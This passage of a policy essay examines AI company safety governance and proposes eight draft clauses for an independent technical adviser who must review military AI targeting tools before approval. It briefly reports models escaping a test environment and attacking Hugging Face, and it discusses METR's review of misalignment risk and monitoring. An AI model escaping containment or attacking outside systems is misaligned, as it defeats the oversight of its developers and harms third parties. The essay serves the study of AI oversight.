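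The May 2026 framework requires the company to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, taking the group's recommendations into account, and to describe foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. A commander's approval of a targeting tool could usefully list such conditions too, for instance by noting that the approval assumes summer weather. The framework does not require executives to answer an objection from the group, so the document could omit the advisers' disagreement, just as Haynes's one-page memo on interrogation omitted the services' objections.

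OpenAI also publishes details of its assessments in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The public can learn a good deal about the tests this way, but may not find out about disagreements over them.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power than the advisory group. According to OpenAI (2025), it can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the conversion in return for a promise that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding on safety and security. That mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, so a director who keeps the promise cannot weigh lost revenue against a safety concern. But the executives decide first, so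 the committee can use its power only if it hears about a disagreement before the launch.

### Anthropic's officer and its outside reviewers

Anthropic gave a stronger role to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the post to the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. In that version, Anthropic also gave the officer a limit to enforce by committing to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

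Under the 2025 version of the policy, the officer approved decisions to train or deploy a model and determined with the chief executive whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. This power was close to concurrence. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the title to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Colleagues would find it hard to ignore someone so senior, but he also helped lead the research that produced the models. His position resembled that of the reactor operators who served as their own shift's adviser.

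Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July 8, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for Risk Reports, which the company publishes with redactions, and for outsiders to review them. According to Anthropic, changes made in April gave a role in this process to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the company's directors. The trust can now request an external review and receives regular briefings. Anthropic still selects the reviewers, but the trust must approve them, a restriction that factories in Gujarat did not face when they chose their own auditors.

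In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the risk report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence. METR also thought less of Anthropic's monitoring because of examples the company had left out of the public version of the report.

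METR saw more than the public did, and it published criticism that was probably unwelcome to Anthropic. Its reasons are more useful than its conclusion, because someone who read only that METR agreed the risk was low would not know that it might not agree about a more capable model. The criticism came about three months after the date to which the claim applied, so it could influence only later releases.

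### Google DeepMind's launch forum

At Google DeepMind, a committee is the main check on a release. Google (2026) reports that a Launch Review forum approves model releases, complemented by an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, if a model has such a capability, staff must write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the safety case before the model goes on general release.

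A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, which NASA failed to do before the *Columbia* accident. But the same company employs the people who write the safety case and the managers who judge it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the April 2026 version of the framework an improvement overall, but describes its new governance section as "thin" and finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. Committee approval also makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether one of the committee's experts objected.

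### The test in India

Companies can also skip their own reviews. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. In a June 2024 New York Times article, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft's 2022 test in India used an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without the board's approval.

Microsoft's spokesman at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. He also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later. OpenAI defended its safety record in general terms.

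This bypassed the approval process, and the later approval did little to fix that. Once users have tried a product and nothing terrible has happened, a board that refuses approval looks obstructive. People who run a small trial may sincerely believe that it does not count as a release. The exemption for pilots at American civilian agencies leaves a similar gap. OpenAI's 2026 framework applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally, so even a small trial with real customers should now count.

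### OpenAI's year of strain

In July 2026 OpenAI split up its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that responsibility passed to senior staff in existing teams, with different people in charge of biological and cyber risks. Nobody seems to have lost a job, but no single team now tracks all the risks. The specialists may hear about problems sooner if they work beside the people who build the models. But they no longer have their own department, and the Safety Advisory Group may find it harder to notice a risk that falls between two teams' responsibilities.

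Weeks before the split, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An adviser consulted only at release would not have helped, because the harm came during testing. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models that reach the "Critical" threshold. For less capable models, it requires them before deployment.

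In August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached the critical threshold. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

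Both decisions were probably expensive, so they are better evidence that OpenAI sometimes puts safety ahead of a launch than any written policy would be. They are weaker evidence about its advisers' role. The Next Web points out that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. The advisory group may have recommended it, or executives may have made it on their own after an embarrassing incident.

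By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The events of August and September support the second claim. But Robinson had been in a good position to compare the published reports with what people said inside the company. His criticism was general and does not establish that executives overruled particular advice. A written record of objections and the executives' answers could settle such questions.

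### Auditors by December 31

The White House has since persuaded several companies to promise outside checks. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use.
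2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

On December 3 the White House announced the first deadlines. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for the controls must be in place by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

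The most promising part is that the auditor reports to the board committee. Directors who receive the auditor's findings themselves do not have to rely on managers to pass on bad news, whereas the officials who approved the *Challenger* launch did.

It is less clear how independent the auditors will be. The announcement set no common rule on who chooses and pays them, so each company will presumably do both, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform. The announced deadlines also leave open who can dismiss an auditor, whether the public will learn the findings, and what the auditor may see, so a company could hire an excellent auditor and show it very little. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

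The auditors will also start a month before the minimum standards are due. They could use that month to point out weaknesses in a company's draft, but they would then be auditing rules they had helped to write.

An audit of controls is also not advice on whether to release a model. An auditor might find in March that a company's monitoring works well, and in April the executives could release a model that their own experts had advised against. Under the accord, nobody would have to tell the auditor about that advice, and the executives would not need the auditor's agreement.

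The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, a company that ignored its auditor would risk mainly its reputation, and only if somebody made the finding public. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory after a bad audit, but the accord gives no regulator a similar power, so the pressure to act on a bad audit would have to come from the companies' own boards.

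## What a rule creating the post would have to say

Work modeled his AI adviser on the staff judge advocate, and a legislature creating the post could also start from the rules for military lawyers. Some of those rules would transfer directly, but others depend on features of legal work that AI testing lacks.

### Where the comparison with lawyers breaks down

A lawyer can tell a commander that the law forbids a strike, while a technical adviser can usually report only a risk. Setting a threshold before anyone tests the tool would remove much of this difference, and the Army has long set such thresholds for people. According to Breaking Defense, General Murray told a conference that a young tank gunner in the Cold War counted as ready for battle if he could tell friend from foe on 80 percent of flash cards.

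The rule also has to specify how much evidence is enough to show that a tool meets the limit. Suppose a tool may miss at most 10 percent of vehicles. If it misses 8 of 100 in a trial, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 percent. If it misses 80 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 6.5 to 10 percent. A commander who hears "8 percent" both times cannot tell that only the second result is good evidence of a pass. The rule should therefore apply the limit to the top of the range.

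Someone other than the approving official should set the limit, because the official might otherwise change it after seeing the results. The standard assessment that Congress ordered in section 1533 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 could eventually provide a limit, but *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that Congress set no performance thresholds. The assessment framework is not due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems.

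The lawyers' license is harder to copy. Army lawyers answer to a state licensing authority as well as to the Army, and Cohen notes that all but two states require an ethics exam for admission to the bar. A government could build a corps of AI testers with a career path and a chief technical adviser within a few years, but licensing them would probably take longer, because testers have not agreed on standards.

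Retesting a sample of the adviser's past work may be slower than imposing personal liability, but it is fairer because it can expose excessive caution as well as leniency. Cohen describes a case of personal liability in which a US Treasury office assessed a $1 million penalty against a corporate compliance officer for failing to keep his company within the money-laundering rules. An adviser who could be fined for a bad clearance, but never for a bad objection, would object to nearly everything.

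Lawyers advise on each operation because the facts of each strike are new. Technical advice is needed mainly at approval and at each update, which helps the technical adviser because there are usually days or weeks to prepare. An approval also needs an expiry date, because a system can get worse without an update. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that models that advise commanders may drift over time in ways their operators cannot detect.

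A technical adviser may need the supplier's help even to run the system, whereas a lawyer can read a treaty without anyone's permission. A contract can secure access to records and engineers, but not an explanation that the supplier doesn't have. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, considers it almost impossible to understand how AI planning software reaches a decision. So the adviser will often have to judge a system by its results, on cases the supplier has not seen.

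### Eight draft clauses

The clauses are written for a US military headquarters. A benefits agency could use most of them with different officials.

*1. The approving official must consult a technical adviser before anyone uses, outside a controlled test, an AI system that recommends targets, estimates civilian harm, or largely determines a decision about a person's rights or benefits.*

This clause is meant to cover software that would otherwise go unreviewed because it is not a weapon, as targeting tools now do under Directive 3000.09. A subcommittee text from May 2026, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would extend the department's policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a similar test, which would cover any system that needs machine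 learning to work and that contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force.

The number of users would be a worse trigger. Section 1533 treats a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a specialized tool for 40 targeting analysts could be left out. The exception for controlled tests follows Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill. The exception would not cover a small trial on real missions or real claimants, so pilots like Microsoft's in India would need advice first.

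*2. The adviser may see all test records, version histories and known failures, may question the supplier's engineers without their managers present, and may run the system on cases of the adviser's choosing. The department may not sign a contract that denies this.*

Direct access to engineers is meant to prevent managers from holding back a warning, as they did before the *Challenger* launch. The Senate bill would partly help by requiring the department to document a system's known limitations and failure modes before approving it.

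The bill would also require suppliers of the most capable models to report certain incidents, some within 72 hours and others within seven days. These are mostly thefts, tampering, security holes and alarming behavior. A supplier that discovered that its tool fails in snow would probably not have to tell anyone, so the contract should also require suppliers to report any newly discovered loss of accuracy.

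*3. The adviser must give written advice within ten working days, and the official may not sign until it is on file. The advice must state which versions, places and purposes the tests covered, what they left out, and what limits on use the adviser recommends.*

The clause combines the British Foreign Office's rule against bypassing advisers with the lesson of Mora's memo, that written advice is harder to put off than spoken advice.

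The deadline stops an adviser from blocking a system by never finishing the review. If the adviser misses it, the official can take the request to the superior named in clause 6. The first page should be clear to a reader without technical training, for example, "The tool found nine out of ten vehicles in summer. Nobody has tried it in snow."

*4. No one may tell the adviser what to conclude. Only the chief technical adviser may reassign an adviser, and the department must give Congress its reasons thirty days before removing the chief. Each combatant command must have at least two advisers.*

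The non-interference clause did not stop Hegseth from dismissing military lawyers or lending them to another department. Congress has already protected some testing capacity by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists a provision that bars the defense secretary from eliminating certain cyber assessment capabilities or red teams (groups that play the attacker) that support operational testing. Writing a fixed number of advisers into the rule would be crude, and the number would go out of date, but the word "sufficient" in the test office's law did not protect its staff.

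*5. Neither the approving official nor any member of the official's staff may prepare or review a report on the adviser's performance. The chief technical adviser writes it, using independent retests of a random sample of the adviser's past work.*

The first sentence adapts the 1968 rule on military judges that Cohen wants to extend to lawyers who advise commanders. Cohen also mentions a weaker protection in the military's manual for courts-martial that stops commanders from giving a defense lawyer a worse evaluation because of how they represented an accused soldier. That would not be enough here, because a commander could still give an adviser a lukewarm report for being hard to work with.

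The idea of retests comes from the Gujarat audits, and they are the main defense against capture. They have to include systems the adviser objected to as well as those the adviser cleared, or objecting would always be the adviser's safe choice. Officials should still be able to complain to the chief about late or unreadable advice.

*6. If the adviser objects, the official may approve the system only after the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has overruled the objection in a signed statement that answers it. In an emergency the official may sign first but must send the file up within 48 hours, and the approval ends after 14 days unless the Vice Chairman confirms it.*

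Concurrence would require the kind of answer that NASA's administrator gave in 2006 and that Haynes's memo on interrogation left out. Naming the superior in advance also stops an official from looking for a friendlier one.

Gillibrand's bill would send every AI system that supports lethal targeting to that level, but this clause would send up only the disputed ones.

*7. The adviser must send the inspector general a copy of every piece of advice. The department must report each override and emergency approval to the armed services committees within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration, and must report again if it extends the period.*

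The second sentence follows the existing rule on waivers of Directive 3000.09. Basumallik and colleagues write that the department must give the committees an unclassified written notice within 30 days, with a classified annex if needed. They also found that Congress may not learn when a waiver has outlasted its expected duration, so they recommend the follow-up notice included here.

Copies of the advice are meant to preserve objections for later, as the military lawyers' memos of 2003 did. The inspector needs copies of all the advice, including clearances, because an adviser captured by the people they advise raises few objections, so few are overridden. A committee that saw only the overrides would conclude that all was well.

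*8. An approval covers only the version, settings, places and purposes it names, and it lapses after a year. After any change to the model, its data, its settings or the conditions of use, the adviser must review the system again or certify in writing that the change is too small to matter.*

This avoids the undefined word "substantial" in Directive 3000.09. The two Army officers writing for the Lieber Institute also suggest a stricter definition for legal reviews. The House text mentions material changes to "software, models, data, or operational context", and the last of these would include the first snowfall. Under the draft clause, the adviser decides whether a change is minor, so the people who want the update cannot make that decision themselves.

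Reviews can also widen an approval. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the difficulty would be loosening restrictions quickly enough as AI improves. An adviser with good test results could recommend loosening them without waiting for the year to end.

### The targeting tool, from October to January

Suppose these clauses are in force in the fall of 2027, when the regional headquarters with the snowbound mountains asks for its targeting tool. The tool may miss no more than 10 percent of vehicles.

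| Date | What happens | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| October 4 | The targeting officers file their request, and the adviser receives a copy. | 1 |
| October 6 | The supplier hands over its records. Every test took place in summer on flat ground. An engineer tells the adviser that the company has no winter footage. | 2 |
| October 15 | The adviser recommends approval for the snow-free valleys. The adviser objects to use in snow until two weeks of local trials show that the tool is within the limit. | 3 |
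| October 18 | The commander expects enemy vehicles to cross the passes within weeks, and asks the Vice Chairman to overrule the objection. | 6 |
| October 22 | The Vice Chairman overrules it until November 30, because the analysts have time to watch only a third of the video from the passes. He requires them to keep searching that third without the tool, and orders trials as soon as snow falls. | 6 |
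| October 25 | The commander signs. | 6 |
| November 8–19 | In the trials, the tool misses 54 of 180 vehicles in snow, or 30 percent. | 8 |
| November 12 | The committees receive notice of the override. | 7 |
| November 30 | The override ends. The headquarters stops using the tool in snow but keeps it for the valleys. | 8 |
| January 10 | The supplier delivers a version trained on winter footage. | 8 |
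| January 13 | The adviser has run it on 1,000 stored images of vehicles in snow. It misses 70, but it also labels several snowplows as armored vehicles. The adviser clears it on condition that an analyst checks every vehicle it flags near a road. | 8 |
| January 14 | The commander signs a new approval that covers snow. | 3 |

The request took three weeks, including ten days for the objection. Stanley's office needs 45 days for its fastest contracts, so the adviser could have finished while the contract was still going through.

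The override was defensible even though the trials went badly. If analysts watch a third of the video and find nine in ten of the vehicles in that third, they find about 30 percent of all the vehicles in the passes. The tool found 70 percent. An adviser who compared the tool only with the 10 percent limit, and not with what the staff could do without it, would have kept a useful tool from a commander who needed it.

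The adviser was still right to object, because a staff that trusted the summer results would have taken an empty list to mean that the valley was empty. The override also had an end date, so somebody had to look at the trial results before December. Under an ordinary approval, the headquarters might have used the old version all winter without measuring how well it worked in snow.

A benefits agency's timeline would be shorter, because the adviser could test the fraud tool on the agency's own claims and then recommend that the agency stop no payment until a caseworker has checked the claim.

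### Speed

Some Army writers think even an instant legal check will be too slow. In *Empowering Army Leaders* (2026), an article in the Army's field artillery journal, Smith would take the lawyer out of the path between the sensor that finds a target and the gun that fires at it. He expects a war against a large, well-armed enemy to be fought from small, scattered command posts with unreliable communications. Brigade lawyers at the Army's National Training Center are already rarely in the forward command post that controls much of the fight.

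Smith, himself a judge advocate, wants lawyers to train officers thoroughly before combat so that the officers can apply the law on their own. He quotes a brigade commander who could not think of one question he would need to ask a lawyer during the fight if the lawyer had done this job well. The article's account of where lawyers sit comes from a telephone interview with one observer at the center, so it is weak evidence about the whole Army. Smith's argument still fits Murray's worry about thirty seconds at the map.

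Giving advice before use also suits technical advice better than legal advice. Officers have to remember the law and apply it to new facts, while a headquarters can build many technical limits into the software. The targeting tool could disable target ranking in snow, or show a warning when the terrain differs from the test sites. Tucker (2026) reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* that one new tool is meant to work faster than any adviser at the commander's side could speak. If the adviser can't help at that point, the advice has to come earlier, as limits on use.

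Limits set in advance can also be dangerous. Murray noted that the Army's defenses against rockets and missiles can already fire automatically at whatever meets preset criteria. In 2003, according to Breaking Defense, Patriot missile batteries in automatic mode mistakenly killed three American and British pilots. An automatic system with flawed criteria will repeat the same mistake quickly, which is a reason to have an expert question the criteria beforehand and to review them when conditions change.

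Some delay would remain, but the House Armed Services Committee text would reduce it by allowing regional test hubs, in the United States and abroad, at sites chosen partly for realistic environmental conditions. With a winter hub, the supplier could have tested the tool in snow before the headquarters asked for it. The text would also require the department's AI chief to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update AI on its shared platforms. Those figures could show whether advisers caused a delay. The emergency procedure would cover cases that still could not wait, as long as someone counts how often commanders use it. If half of all approvals were emergencies, either the ten-day deadline would be too long or commanders would be avoiding the review.

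### Too few advisers

If a command uses six systems that the rule covers and each update takes three working days to review, quarterly updates to each system would require 24 reviews and 72 days of work a year. Monthly updates would require 72 reviews and 216 days, nearly all of one person's working year before allowing for leave, trials or emergencies. Two advisers for each of the 11 combatant commands would make 22, besides the chief and the people who do the retests. The Pentagon office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts.

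That office's experience also shows how other work can distract advisers. Oliverio reports that its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that officials blamed other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI. The auditors recommended a formal charter for the council. A charter for technical advisers should bar unrelated duties, such as those of the reactor adviser who led the fire brigade.

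Congress would also have to fund the post. The AI Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior defense officials that Congress directed to plan for more advanced AI, has no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the committee could become a box-checking exercise.

Advisers could reduce their workload by sharing results. One adviser could test a new version of a system that many headquarters use, and the others would check only what differs locally, such as terrain or settings. The rule could also begin with lethal targeting and add other uses as the corps grows. A commander still waiting for an adviser would have no more protection than now, but sending unqualified people to fill the gap would be worse, because their clearances would look the same as those of qualified advisers.

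### Who answers for the result

Requiring another signature can let everyone blame someone else. The commander can say the adviser cleared the tool, the adviser can say the supplier withheld a failure, and the Vice Chairman can say he relied on both. Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill would require a clearly identified human decision-maker, or a chain of them, for each high-risk use. Any such decision-maker would need training in how the system fails and the practical ability to stop it.

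A technical adviser fits this arrangement if the rule states what each person is responsible for. The adviser is responsible for describing the tests accurately, and the commander is responsible for using the system. If the Vice Chairman overrules an objection, responsibility for that decision moves up to him, and the commander can fairly point to his statement.

The rule should add that a clearance protects the official only within its stated limits. It should not protect an official whose staff uses the tool in a blizzard when the adviser cleared it for snow-free valleys, or an official who withheld something from the adviser. The commander could also state the accepted risk in one sentence, in his or her own words. People find it harder to sign a sentence about missed vehicles than to sign a form, and an investigator could tell from the sentence whether the commander had understood the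 advice.

### Leaders who want no advice

Hegseth called military lawyers potential "roadblocks", and his January 2026 AI strategy includes the phrase "speed wins". One can offer such a leader a practical argument for technical advisers. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". An adviser who discovers before the enemy does that a tool fails in snow is useful even to a commander who cares only about winning.

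If the leadership is not persuaded, the post would need a statute, because the Barrier Removal Board could waive a directive. Even then, a secretary could comply with the statute and still leave the posts empty. The statute should therefore send every approval at a headquarters without an adviser to the Vice Chairman. An empty post would then slow approvals down, which would give the people who want systems quickly a reason to fill it.

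Congress could go further and forbid spending on any covered system that has no adviser's statement on file. Courts might also help at a benefits agency, since a claimant whose payments had stopped could point to the missing advice, but people hit by a military strike will seldom have that chance.

A secretary who controls the Vice Chairman's future could still get an override for every objection. Each override would need a signed answer to a specific technical point, and the committees would receive that answer within 30 days. A secretary might accept these requirements for an important system, but probably not for every tool that a supplier wanted to sell.
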